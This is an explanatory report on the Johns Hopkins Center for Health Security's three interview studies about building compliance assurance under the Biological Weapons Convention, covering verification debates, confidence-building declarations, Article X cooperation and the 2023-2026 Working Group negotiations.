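# The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention

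## The treaty, its missing verification system and the Center's role

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the international treaty that bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, becoming the first multilateral disarmament treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons, according to *The Next 50 Years* (2025), an explainer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit. By December 2026 it had 189 states parties (countries bound by the treaty) and four signatories that had not ratified it, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The treaty has no system for checking whether states parties comply.

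The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research group in Baltimore, has spent several years studying how governments could become more certain of one another's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention while the treaty has no verification system. Its main work on this question is three interview studies, published in 2022, 2024 and 2025. The interviewees were mostly diplomats and experts who deal with the treaty's short text and an argument over policing it that dates from the early 1990s.

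### What the treaty requires

Seven of the treaty's fifteen articles come up constantly in that argument. In brief, they commit states parties to the following:

- Article I: never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the means of delivering them for hostile purposes.
- Article III: do not transfer these things to anyone, or help anyone to make or acquire them.
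- Article IV: take the domestic measures necessary to prohibit and prevent such activity on national territory.
- Article V: consult and cooperate with other states parties to solve problems that arise over the treaty.
- Article VI: cooperate with any investigation that the UN Security Council opens after one state party complains that another has broken the treaty.
- Article VII: assist a state party if the Security Council decides that a violation has put it in danger.
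- Article X: exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology as fully as possible, and apply the treaty without hampering economic or technological development.

Use in war falls under an older agreement, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, though states parties read the BWC as ruling it out too.

The treaty does not spell out most of these duties in detail. Article IV, for example, sets no standard for the laws a country must pass, a gap that interviewees raised in *BWC Assurance* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2022), the first of the Center's three studies. Articles III and X can also conflict, since an export control that one government regards as its duty under Article III can look to the importing country like a breach of Article X. That tension is old. *BWC Article X* (Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the Soviet bloc proposed the first draft language on cooperation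 in 1971, largely copying it from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that non-aligned countries then pushed to strengthen it. The cooperation provision gave countries that had never considered a biological weapons programme a reason to join.

States parties have seldom used the treaty's articles for addressing suspected violations. In 2022 Russia invoked Article V, for only the second time, and then Article VI, for the first time. It alleged that US-supported public health laboratories in Ukraine violated Article I. Ukraine and the United States replied that their partnership was legitimate and that they had documented it publicly for years. The Security Council, where five permanent members hold vetoes, rejected Russia's draft resolution.

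### Why there is no inspectorate

Other treaties on weapons of mass destruction have inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear inspectors can do much of this by measuring how much material a site holds and comparing the result with its records.

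Material accounting is hard to apply to biology because organisms multiply, so a small undeclared sample can become a large stock. A more fundamental problem is that whether an item is lawful under Article I depends on its purpose. The same strain and the same fermenter may be lawful in a vaccine plant and unlawful in a weapons programme, which is why specialists call such equipment and research dual-use. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) concludes that material accounting will not work for this treaty. Relevant work also goes on in government, company, university and even amateur laboratories, and no inspectorate could watch them all. NTI accepts these difficulties but still considers much better transparency feasible.

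States parties tried to build a verification system. In the early 1990s an expert group known as VEREX examined possible measures, and in 1994 a Special Conference created the Ad Hoc Group, which went on to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty that would have included verification. Cooperation under Article X was among the most bitterly disputed parts of those talks. Non-aligned countries wanted a Cooperation Committee, but others objected to giving it the power to judge how well each state implemented Article X or to prescribe new measures. Delegations also disagreed about export controls. Some considered the controls that the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, coordinates among its members discriminatory, and a few called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between states parties.

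In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and withdrew its support for the negotiations, which then collapsed. American officials were still defending the reasoning behind this decision at a treaty meeting in 2018, arguing that nobody could produce evidence that every biological activity in a country complies with the treaty. Most states parties that have spoken on the matter want a binding protocol, and Shearer and colleagues describe the United States as largely alone in publicly opposing one. The Ad Hoc Group's mandate, which dates from 1994, has never formally lapsed. When states parties set up a new body in 2022, they recorded that it did not replace or alter that mandate.

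### Consensus and a very small secretariat

States parties meet every year, and about every five years they hold a Review Conference, which assesses the treaty and takes the major decisions. They decide by consensus, so one delegation can block a measure that all the others accept. As a result, the conferences have agreed on only modest measures since 1975. The best known are the confidence-building measures (CBMs), introduced in 1986, under which states parties submit annual declarations on laboratories, biodefense, outbreaks, laws and vaccine plants.

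The Sixth Review Conference established the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), the treaty's secretariat in Geneva, in 2006. The unit services meetings, distributes the CBM declarations and reports on how many countries submit them, maintains a database of offers and requests for help under Article X, and assists countries that ask. Its formal role does not include analysing the declarations. It is also too small to run inspections, even if states parties agreed to them. It had three staff when the Center finished its first study in 2022. In March 2025 NTI put the figure at four, with an annual budget of about $2.1 million, compared with roughly $94 million for the OPCW.

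### The Working Group, 2023 to 2026

The Ninth Review Conference, in December 2022, broke two decades of deadlock by creating the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. Its mandate, which the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces, is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" on seven topics:

- cooperation and assistance under Article X
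- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII
- organizational, institutional and financial arrangements

The conference also asked the group to design two standing mechanisms, one to support Article X cooperation and the other to review advances in science and advise states parties on them. It gave the group 60 working days over four years and urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

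The delegations disagreed about how to strengthen the convention. China, Iran and Russia favoured the traditional route, a single binding agreement of the kind that failed in 2001, according to Littlewood and Lentzos. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union preferred to build on existing practices step by step rather than wait for a single agreement. A large and mixed group of countries fell between these positions, many of them sympathetic to a binding agreement but willing to accept whatever worked. By late 2024 the two mechanisms had advanced furthest, while the discussion of verification remained mostly conceptual.

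In December 2024, the group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, tried to secure that progress by proposing a Special Conference in 2025 that would establish both mechanisms and free the remaining time for harder subjects. Many states parties supported him, but the meeting could not reach consensus. Some delegations were unwilling to settle part of the agenda before the rest.

Meyer then began drafting the whole package, circulating a working text in August 2025 and a draft final report dated 1 October 2025. Besides the two mechanisms, the draft proposed training for countries that struggle with their CBM declarations, a review of the CBM forms in every five-year cycle, a platform for voluntary transparency exercises, and international networks for laboratories and for biosecurity education. The December 2025 session ended without adopting it. Guthrie (2025) observed that this eased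 the pressure on that month's annual meeting of states parties, which might otherwise have had to act on the report. The group added a week in February 2026 by shortening its August session. Guthrie (2026) reported in *The BWC Working Group* that the opening day of that week brought few significant advances but many small movements towards agreement.

Richard Guthrie, one of the experts the Center interviewed for its 2022 study, has written daily reports on BWC meetings since 2006. They are the fullest public record of what happened next. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2026) describes the penultimate session, held on 17–21 August 2026. Delegates worked from a draft that marked text settled in formal session in green and text settled only in informal talks in yellow. The chair hoped to begin by getting the yellow text formally settled. But the first yellow paragraph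 drew an objection, other objections followed, and he sent everyone home early on the opening day. Later in the week, small groups made more progress, completing the section on confidence-building and almost all the sub-paragraphs on what future verification talks should cover.

By the ISU's count, 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow when the session closed. The figure flatters the state of the talks. Delegations accept individual paragraphs on the understanding that the whole report will pass, and if it fails they owe nothing to what they agreed along the way. The remaining few per cent also contained the oldest disputes:

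- Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refused export licences and object to sanctions, while exporting countries insist on their sovereign right to decide.
- Delegations had not settled whether any verification arrangement might be legally binding, a point on which the United States raised questions.
- The United States resisted letting donors that are not states parties, such as the European Union, pay into a trust fund for cooperation. Every other delegation that spoke on the point favoured a wider pool of donors.
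- The chair had set aside two questions for later: whether the new bodies must themselves work by consensus, and what powers the annual meeting of states parties should have over them.

Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions to the general direction of the report. In his day-by-day account, however, the United States stood alone on the trust fund and on the rules for selecting scientific experts.

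The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to run until 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a video message on the first day, urged delegates to agree on the report that week. An adopted report would still need approval from states parties at the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that he was optimistic about December, but that the process risked "imploding" without agreement. Some individual delegates had already begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie thought the Geneva Protocol was an obvious candidate.

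### The Center and its three studies

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was founded in 1998 and is part of the university's Bloomberg School of Public Health. It works on epidemics and disasters in general, including biological weapons. It has no vote in Geneva, where only states parties make decisions.

Matthew Shearer is the lead author of all three studies, and his senior colleague Gigi Kwik Gronvall worked with him on each. They chose "assurance" to mean the degree of certainty that states parties are meeting their obligations, hoping to encourage discussion of compliance without the negative associations of "verification". The 2022 study was broad. *BWC confidence-building measures*, published by Shearer, Potter and colleagues in 2024, examined the annual declarations, and the 2025 study examined Article X. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organization, funded the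 series.

| Study | Subject | Interviews | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Verification, compliance and assurance | 36, covering 20 countries | August 2020 to July 2021 |
| 2024 | Confidence-building measures | 37, with 53 people from 24 countries | May 2023 to January 2024 |
| 2025 | Article X cooperation | 35, with 48 people from 26 countries | June 2024 to January 2025 |

An outside group like this can reach delegates in several ways. The most visible is a statement at the annual meeting's informal session for nongovernmental organizations, listed, for instance, in the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional programme of work* (2025). The Center's director, Tom Inglesby, delivered its statement in 2017, and staff used the same trip to meet participants in two dialogues the Center was running, one between the United States and southeast Asian countries and the other between the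 United States and India, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security delivers NGO statement* (2017). Organizations can also hold side events, such as talks and panels, alongside the official meetings. Many delegations are short-staffed, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that outside groups can supply them with technical explanation and independent analysis.

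The interviews also gave the Center direct contact with some of the people running the negotiations. For the 2024 study, it interviewed the Working Group's chair at the time and its facilitators for transparency and for verification. For the 2025 study, it interviewed the former chair, both facilitators for cooperation, and the ISU. No one can trace how far these conversations changed anyone's mind.

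One piece of the Center's work reached the negotiating text. In 2021, the Center worked with Tianjin University and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, to produce the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model for scientists' codes of conduct. The chair's draft of October 2025 welcomed the guidelines as a useful model. In August 2026, the United States proposed deleting that sentence, Iran wanted to weaken it, and China refused to accept anything weaker than "acknowledge". China could point to earlier text that used the stronger word "endorse".

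The Center has had uneven access to governments. For the 2025 study it sent nearly 150 invitations to 84 delegations, and most went unanswered. Shearer and colleagues suspect that they often had the wrong contact details, but they also recognize that some governments may not want to talk to an American organization, even off the record. Officials from Russia and China spoke to the Center for the 2022 study. The 2025 study lists no participants from either country, and neither study lists any from Iran. The 2025 study therefore had to rely on public statements and working papers for the views of several governments that care most about export controls and sanctions.

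## Verification, compliance and the Center's idea of assurance

Shearer and his colleagues began their 2022 study after noticing that officials and specialists used the same words, above all "verification", to mean different things. They set out to record those meanings and to find measures that could make governments more certain of one another's compliance without a protocol. They posted a preprint in April 2022, eight months before the Ninth Review Conference, and the journal version appeared online in *The Nonproliferation Review* in May 2023.

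### How the Center ran the study

The team held 36 remote interviews, 16 with people who worked on or with national delegations and 20 with independent experts, including ISU staff and former delegates. Interviewers first asked each person to define "verification", "compliance", "confidence", "monitoring" and "strengthen", then asked what would make them more certain that states parties were meeting their obligations. The interviewers promised not to attribute remarks, so readers can't tell which country "one state party" refers to.

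Several team members took notes at each interview, producing 93 sets of notes. Three coders then tagged passages using a list of 219 themes, applying 10,307 tags in all. The team looked most closely at themes that came up in at least ten interviews, or that delegations and experts raised at clearly different rates. It also kept some themes it had judged important beforehand, so that rarer views would not drop out. The counts only guided the reading and do not show how many governments hold a given opinion, so the team refers to "some" or "multiple" interviewees.

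The study has other limits. The team worked from notes because it could not transcribe the recordings itself and did not want to send sensitive audio to an outside service. It held every interview in English, which is a drawback in a study of what words mean. Several delegations never answered their invitations. Of the 36 people Shearer and colleagues name, 13 were in the United Kingdom or the United States, and two of the experts, Jez Littlewood and James Revill, had already published arguments for an incremental approach to the treaty. The interviews therefore show the range of opinion well, but they are weak evidence of how common each opinion is.

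### What people mean by verification

Interviewees disagreed about "verification" more than about any other term. Their answers fall into roughly four meanings, which some of them combined:

- Proof of innocence: concrete evidence that nothing forbidden is going on in a country. People who held this view conceded that biology does not allow it.
- Greater transparency: formal measures that make hidden work less likely and others more confident, while leaving a good deal of uncertainty.
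- Checking declarations: confirming that what a country has reported about its facilities, equipment or pathogens is accurate.
- A continuing process: repeated rounds of gathering information, following up and reassessing, with no final certificate.

The American officials who in 2018 defended the rejection of the protocol were objecting to verification in the sense of proof. Many supporters of verification want only greater transparency, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things. One delegation told the Center that the protocol negotiations had already settled the definition of verification. Others said that no consensus existed, or that the meaning had changed since.

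Interviewees also disagreed about which duties a verification system should cover. Some would check only the prohibitions in Articles I to III, while others would also include national laws, assistance and cooperation. A poor country with no weapons programme but inadequate legislation could pass the narrower check and fail the broader one.

Interviewees were split in the same way on compliance, which most understood as meeting treaty obligations. Some reserved "violation" for breaches of the prohibitions and called any other shortfall "noncompliance", using a milder "technical" category for lapses such as late reports. Others gave every article similar weight. A few pointed out that being in compliance differs from being found in compliance, because the finding depends on an outside assessor.

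"Confidence" was a vaguer term, closer to a feeling than a standard, though several people wanted evidence behind it. "Monitoring" meant gathering information over time, actively through inspections and interviews or passively by reading declarations, but it does not by itself produce a verdict. Many interviewees had the most trouble with "strengthen." Several regarded it as code for verification because it appears in the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The word is also in the title of the present Working Group.

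In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a policy brief for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) define compliance as the requirement and verification as the means of judging whether a country meets it. They would replace the yes-or-no verdict with a scale that runs from full compliance, through building towards it, to purposeful non-compliance. This would distinguish a country that lacks capacity from one that is cheating, although somebody would still have to decide which failures were purposeful.

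### Why counting fails and intent is hard to judge

Material accounting works at nuclear sites because plutonium does not multiply. A bacterial culture that doubles every half hour grows about a millionfold in ten hours. A laboratory could report its stocks accurately on Monday, grow a large batch that week and destroy it before the next count. Records that matched the stocks would therefore prove little, and a missing vial might just be a clerical error.

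Intent is also hard to verify, because dual-use equipment and strains can serve either peaceful or hostile purposes. One interviewee said verification would be straightforward if a clear line divided offensive from defensive work. States parties also have not agreed whether the country under assessment would have to show that its work was peaceful, or the assessors would have to show that it was not. Shearer and colleagues heard that politics intrudes further at each stage, from collecting data to interpreting them. Several interviewees cited the dispute over the origins of the COVID-19 virus and expected worse if an outbreak were seriously suspected to be deliberate.

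Zakaria and Naik think that lists of dangerous pathogens and visits to the highest-containment laboratories are no longer enough, since a harmless organism can be modified to make it dangerous and a network of small laboratories could do weapons work. They would also watch for unusual purchases, odd patterns of disease or a sudden expansion of medical countermeasures. Investigators could use these signs to decide where to look, but they would still have to determine a government's purpose, since one preparing honestly for a pandemic would also expand its countermeasures.

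### The argument for assurance

The Center's case has four steps:

1. Delegations and experts attach different meanings to the key words.
2. This obstructs negotiation, because people may be bargaining over different things.
3. Partial measures can increase certainty even if only some countries take part.
4. States parties should therefore combine such measures step by step while talks on a protocol continue.

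The claim that verification has no agreed meaning is the best supported. NTI's *Creating a Verification Protocol* (2022) also reports "virtually no agreement" on what verification should mean, and Zakaria and Naik report no universal understanding of it. But both cite the Center's interviews for this point, so they add little independent support.

It is harder to show that the confusion obstructs negotiation. Many interviewees thought the main barriers were political, and the history supports that view. The Ad Hoc Group spent years on detailed treaty text, which defines terms more precisely than any discussion of them, and its talks still collapsed. One delegation told the Center that others exploit the ambiguity deliberately, to spread confusion or provoke a reaction, which an agreed glossary would not prevent. Dando and Whitby (2025) add that some states that had seemed to stall during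 the protocol talks became keen advocates of verification after the talks failed. A government risks nothing by supporting verification while another country is blocking the negotiations.

Shearer and colleagues accept that the stalemate may be more political than technical. They reply that agreeing on definitions is itself political work and may have to come first, since the purpose of verification determines how much uncertainty states can tolerate. The point is fair but limited. A government that learns its opponents want transparency rather than proof loses one reason to refuse, though it may have others.

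The third step, on partial measures, met the sharpest objection in the interviews. In peer review, a government invites foreign officials and experts to see how it applies the treaty at home. In voluntary visits, it opens particular facilities to them. The host decides which rooms, people and records the visitors see. One delegation said these measures give only a "false sense of assurance". Supporters replied that the aim is to show whether a country has working laws and oversight, and to let others copy what works, rather than to catch cheats.

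That defence works only if everyone claims no more than that a good visit is evidence of competent regulation, since it reveals almost nothing about a secret programme elsewhere. One expert argued that small groups of countries can still put pressure on the rest, as they did with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But those treaties bind their members, unlike a group set up for voluntary visits, and the governments that worry others most have the least reason to join such a group.

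Another delegation opposed assurance partly because it cannot replace verification, but granted that it would make states more predictable to one another and ease tensions. The Center agrees that assurance is no replacement and intends it to run alongside talks on a protocol. Even some interviewees who wanted a binding protocol preferred gradual steps to continued stalemate. But anonymous interviews do not commit governments to anything, and in December 2024 some delegations refused one such step, the early adoption of the two mechanisms. Willing countries can bypass such a refusal by acting on their own, but this leaves out the unwilling ones.

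A binding system would also face resistance. One delegation that supported verification told the Center that intrusive measures would be unacceptable because they encroach on sovereignty. According to *Verifying the BWC* (2023), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, any system must be intrusive enough to detect possible non-compliance while respecting legitimate security and commercial interests. It must also be cheap to run, and the risk of detection must make violations less attractive. No government has yet shown how to meet all these conditions.

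### The measures on offer

Interviewees proposed nothing new. Several said that ideas for checking compliance were exhausted, and one joked that the treaty would be perfect if states could somehow combine every past proposal. Most preferred packages to any single measure, because each one answers a different question. Besides better declarations and more cooperation, they discussed the following:

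| Measure | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review and voluntary visits | A view of national laws, oversight and laboratory practice | The host controls access |
| Inspections, either routine or in response to a suspicion | Direct checks on a site or a declaration | No treaty body can carry them out, and procedures would need consensus |
| Remote monitoring | Selected information with less risk to trade secrets | It covers only what the host agrees to share |
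| Article V consultations | Answers to a specific concern | States seldom use them, and the request can look like an accusation |
| A larger ISU | Staff to analyse information and coordinate other measures | It needs money and a new mandate |

Article V has a large advantage over the other options because it is already in the treaty, so one state party can ask another for an explanation without waiting for agreement on a new instrument. Interviewees from three delegations were among those who favoured using it more. They also valued it because concerns that states parties resolve among themselves need not go to the Security Council. One interviewee thought states parties would struggle to get a concern back from the Council once it was there.

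States have used Article V so rarely that invoking it sounds like an accusation of cheating, which makes them even more reluctant to use it. If governments regularly asked one another about unexplained outbreaks or new high-containment laboratories, their questions might seem less accusatory. They would need to agree on procedures, including how to submit a question and how soon to expect an answer. They would also need restraint, since a hostile government could use a routine channel to repeat the same accusation every year.

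### Russia's allegations about laboratories in Ukraine

The Center finished its interviews before Russia brought its complaint in 2022, but it had spoken to the head of Russia's BWC delegation and a member of the presidium of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences. The dispute is a severe test of the case for assurance. Russia began with Article V, the channel that interviewees wanted states to use more. The public records that Ukraine and the United States cited in reply did not satisfy Russia, which took the complaint to the Security Council.

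No one disputed that the laboratories existed or that the United States supported them. The dispute was over their purpose, which is the hardest thing to establish from biological evidence. States parties had no agreed burden of proof and no neutral body to collect records or samples. A voluntary visit would not have helped much either, because Russia was at war with Ukraine and had no reason to trust a tour that Ukraine arranged.

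Assurance measures are unlikely to change the mind of an accuser in that position. Their value is to the other states parties, which have to decide whom to believe and can do so more easily with years of consistent records to consult. A binding inspectorate could have offered them more, since its staff could have gathered evidence under rules that neither side controlled, but it would still have reported to governments with strong reasons to reject an unwelcome finding. The case does not show whether routine consultations would work, because Russia invoked Article V in wartime and the procedure had been used only once before in nearly half a century.

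Guthrie reported that Russia was still pressing the Working Group in August 2026 to include its proposed declaration on military laboratories abroad.

### From the Center's requests to the draft on verification

In their preprint, Shearer and colleagues asked the Ninth Review Conference for several things:

- enough time for the Meetings of Experts, the treaty's technical sessions, with a wide choice of topics
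- specific discussion of terms such as "verification" and "compliance", even if it did not end in consensus
- more staff, more money and a broader mandate for the ISU
- working procedures and wider participation for instruments that already exist, including Article V consultations

They warned that if the conference did not expand the ISU, the next chance would probably not come until the Tenth Review Conference.

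The conference partly met these requests. The new Working Group gave delegations a place to discuss compliance and verification, and the ISU gained one post, but only for 2023 to 2027. The group's mandate did not define the disputed terms or mention Article V.

Meanwhile, the United States and Russia had both used the Center's term "assurance" in statements at a treaty meeting in November 2021, after their officials had taken part in the interviews. Shearer and colleagues noted the coincidence but declined to speculate about its cause; the word had also appeared in earlier writing on the treaty. At the 2022 conference the United States asked how states could "enhance mutual assurance", and Dando and Whitby date the end of the two-decade stalemate to that statement. If they are right, a change in American policy ended the stalemate, and the language used to express the change made it easier.

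Under the BWC Working Group chair's draft of October 2025, states parties would set up another open-ended group, solely for compliance and verification. It would develop concrete measures, possibly including the legally binding ones that delegations still dispute. It should consider inspections and off-site methods, mandatory declarations, ways to investigate allegations, and the option of a dedicated organization. Several passages resemble the Center's approach. The group would examine how measures work together, and countries could test methods with industry and submit the results. The draft is closer to the sceptics' position on voluntary transparency exercises, which it accepts as useful input but "not a substitute for verification". The ISU would grow to seven staff by making the temporary post permanent and adding three more.

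The draft still does not define verification, but it sets the standard that methods should be able to provide "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance". This standard is weaker than proof but stronger than openness, and delegations could argue for years over what counts as credible.

According to Guthrie, the Dutch facilitator brought delegations close to agreement on the new group's scope in August 2026 by borrowing from Article I's wording on prohibitions. India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all states parties.

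The October draft provisionally scheduled 20 days of meetings a year. In *BTWC Working Group*, a statement to the negotiators, the Government of the Netherlands called this moderate by past standards but possibly a lot in present circumstances, and asked whether other countries could spare national experts for that long. The new group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless states parties called a Special Conference sooner.

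## Declarations and cooperation as evidence of compliance

A new group on verification would need years to produce results, so states parties will keep judging one another's compliance largely by what governments choose to disclose. Their most regular disclosures are the annual declarations known as confidence-building measures (CBMs). Cooperation under Article X can also provide evidence, because countries that train together or share laboratory equipment see some of each other's work. The Center studied the declarations first and then cooperation.

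### What the CBM forms ask

States parties drew up the first forms in 1987 and expanded them at the Third Review Conference in 1991. They last made a substantive change in 2011, when they dropped Form D, on promoting contacts between scientists. A cover sheet, Form 0, lets a government tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each of the other forms.

| Form | What it asks for | Why an accurate answer may settle little |
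|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories | Much work on dangerous pathogens does not need the highest level of containment, and the form may miss the laboratories that do it |
| A, part 2 | Biodefense programmes | Governments differ on what counts as biodefense |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Online services report outbreaks sooner |
| C | Scientific publications | Public databases already list most of them |
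| E | Laws and regulations | A list of laws does not show how officials apply them |
| F | Past offensive programmes | It concerns history, not present work |
| G | Vaccine production plants | The plants may not match a country's main disease threats, and vaccine supply chains cross borders |

Most of these weaknesses came up in interviews for Shearer and colleagues' 2024 study. Interviewees added that a small team can now do work that once required large-scale production. Staff numbers and laboratory space therefore reveal less than they did in the 1980s.

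Even a complete and truthful declaration may not reassure anyone. When a government lists a biodefense laboratory, for example, no treaty body checks or analyses the entry, and other governments have no agreed way to ask about it short of a formal consultation under Article V. Governments may file in any of the six official UN languages, but the treaty has no budget for translation. One interviewee recalled an estimate that human translators would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget.

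Suspicions about other governments also make an honest government's declarations less credible. Interviewees broadly suspected certain states parties of leaving out or disguising prohibited work, but they knew that other gaps come from mistranslated terms, overworked officials or plain mistakes. A reader who finds a gap usually can't tell whether it is deliberate. Many interviewees therefore treated the declarations as one source to compare with other information about a country.

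The declarations are more clearly useful to the governments that write them. Many delegations told the Center that compiling one taught them what biological work was going on in their country, whom to contact about it and where their laws fell short. Interviewees from poorer countries also valued the declarations as a way to find partners for cooperation.

### Who files a declaration

In 2023, 104 states parties filed declarations, about 56 per cent of the membership and the first total above 100. Before 2021, the number had never exceeded half the membership. Only 31 of the 2023 declarations were public (30 per cent of those filed, and about 17 per cent of the membership). Other governments can read all of the declarations, but outside researchers, who could do some of the analysis that governments have no time for, can read only the public ones.

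The first declaration takes the most work because officials have to find out which ministries, universities and companies do relevant work and whom to ask in each. In later years they can update the previous version. Shearer and colleagues counted 128 states parties that had filed at least once by 2020. Of these, 88 (69 per cent) filed in at least half of the years after their first declaration. Without the early adopters, which had filed consistently since the first five years, the share was 60 per cent (54 of 90).

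These figures fit the idea that help with a first filing leads to lasting participation, but they don't establish it. Countries that have started filing probably had more staff or more interest than those that never have, and a country that needed outside help might stop when the help ends. The test is also lenient for recent starters, because a state that first filed in 2020 had only three later years to count, and two filings were enough.

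The Center attributes low participation to a vicious circle. Many declarations are missing and hardly anyone analyses the rest, so governments see little value in them and put in little effort, which keeps the collection poor. Shearer and colleagues want to reverse this by reducing the work each declaration takes. That would bring in more declarations and make analysis of them more informative, which would give governments a reason to keep filing.

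The part of this argument about effort has better support, because delegations described the burden from experience. Small disarmament teams often handle several treaties and health agreements at once, and interviewees complained of reporting fatigue. The part about analysis is more speculative. Filings passed 50 per cent of the membership and later 100 in a year without any central analysis, so something else must have driven that growth. Shearer and colleagues acknowledge that analysis could even discourage governments from filing if they took it for an audit. The interviews also could not show why other countries do not file, because 17 of the 23 interviews with delegations were with regular filers and only two were with countries that had filed rarely or never.

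### Remedies with and without consensus

The Center separated changes that would probably need consensus from steps that willing governments could take immediately. The table compares the Center's main proposals with the BWC Working Group chair's draft of October 2025.

| Proposal | Needs consensus? | In the October 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the forms | Yes | A review starting at the Tenth Review Conference, then one in every five-year cycle |
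| Analyse declarations centrally | Yes, if a treaty body does it | The ISU would compile "factual information" to help states parties spot trends |
| Create a forum for questions about declarations | Yes, if formal | No such forum |
| Help countries with a first declaration | No | ISU training and a network of volunteer experts |
| Let countries start with one or two forms | No | Encouraged as an interim step towards full declarations |
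| Publish declarations | No | No measure on publication |
| Improve the online filing system | No | The ISU would make it easier to use |

The draft most closely matches the Center's proposals on help for countries that struggle to file declarations. The Center cannot be credited with all of this, since Japan led a proposal for step-by-step filing at the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, before the Center began its interviews on the subject. Shearer and colleagues doubted that the Working Group had time to write new forms and suggested a dedicated group for 2028 to 2031. The draft would start that work at about the same time, but would open it to proposals that have already been made.

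Russia has proposed changing the declaration forms so that countries must declare plants that make animal vaccines and military biological work outside their own territory. Several interviewees thought the proposal was politically motivated and feared that it would cast suspicion on legitimate projects in poorer countries. One was interested in the information but could not take the proposal seriously because of the motive they saw behind it. A review of the forms could therefore turn into another dispute over laboratories in Ukraine.

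The draft doesn't mention publication, which is a missed opportunity because publication is one of the easiest remedies on the list. Some governments that restrict their declarations already disclose similar or more sensitive information elsewhere, for example in reports on Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Interviewees suspected that some governments had chosen restricted access years ago and never reviewed the setting. Several delegations favoured letting a country publish most of its declaration and withhold particular parts. Publication would also let other governments use the automatic translation that the ISU announced for the filing system in 2023, which works only on public declarations because it relies on outside software.

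According to Guthrie, delegates had settled about half of the draft by the end of the December 2025 session and have revised it repeatedly since. The confidence-building section was among the last to progress. In August 2026, Peru's facilitator tried to balance possible new forms against voluntary measures such as visits. Iran and the United States both asked for more time. Guthrie reported that delegates provisionally accepted an updated paragraph that afternoon, completing the section.

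### Are declarations compulsory, and do they displace verification?

In 1986, states parties called the declarations "politically binding measures", and they have disagreed ever since about what that means. Some delegations argue that submitting declarations is obligatory because Review Conferences adopted them by consensus, which gives them the same standing as decisions on annual dues or meeting dates. Others argue that it is voluntary because the treaty text does not mention declarations and the duty to submit them has no legal force. Both views had substantial support in the Center's interviews.

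The first reading is stronger on how the decision was made, but practice supports the second. For more than three decades, at least half of the members filed no declaration in any given year, and the treaty has no penalty for this. Even the comparison with dues is awkward, because the chair's draft proposes payment plans for countries at least three years in arrears. A legal duty might raise the number of declarations without making states more candid, and several interviewees would accept such a duty only as part of a wider agreement that included verification.

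That condition comes from a fear that better declarations would replace verification. Shearer and colleagues reject the idea that states must choose between the two. They see improved declarations as a step towards verification and expect them to remain useful during the transition to any protocol and perhaps after it. However, their history of the forms gives the sceptics some support. Some experts believe that the poor quality of the early declarations helped persuade states parties to negotiate a protocol in the 1990s. If so, good declarations might have weakened the demand for one.

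But the declarations stayed weak for two decades after the protocol failed, and no verification system resulted. Holding back improvements does definite harm and has no visible benefit. The October 2025 draft responds to the fear by stating that CBMs "can complement but should not substitute for verification". It would also have the proposed verification group consider mandatory declarations that fit with the existing forms, which would give governments a reason to improve those forms now.

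### What Article X obliges countries to do

Nobody doubts that Article X is binding, since it is part of the treaty, but there is disagreement about how much cooperation it requires and what kind. For their 2025 study, Shearer and colleagues put this question to delegations, independent experts and staff of international organizations that run their own assistance programmes.

Many interviewees from non-aligned and poorer countries saw development as a central purpose of the treaty. One described a "grand bargain" in which countries give up biological weapons for good and gain access to biology for peaceful uses. Interviewees from richer countries more often saw it as a disarmament treaty and thought assistance under it should focus on deliberate threats, for instance by helping countries write laws or secure laboratories. One expert argued that Article X was meant only to stop the treaty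 from obstructing legitimate work. The text does little to support that view, since it commits states parties to "facilitate" the fullest possible exchange as well as to avoid hampering development.

Positions also depended on the question asked. One donor delegation wanted credit under Article X for a broad range of health projects, but argued that a new treaty mechanism should coordinate a much narrower range.

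The treaty's database of offers and requests shows the same divide. It held 76 requests and 30 offers. Requests tended to be for equipment, technology and broader capacity, while offers tended to concern non-proliferation and national laws, so more offers of the same sort would leave many requests unanswered.

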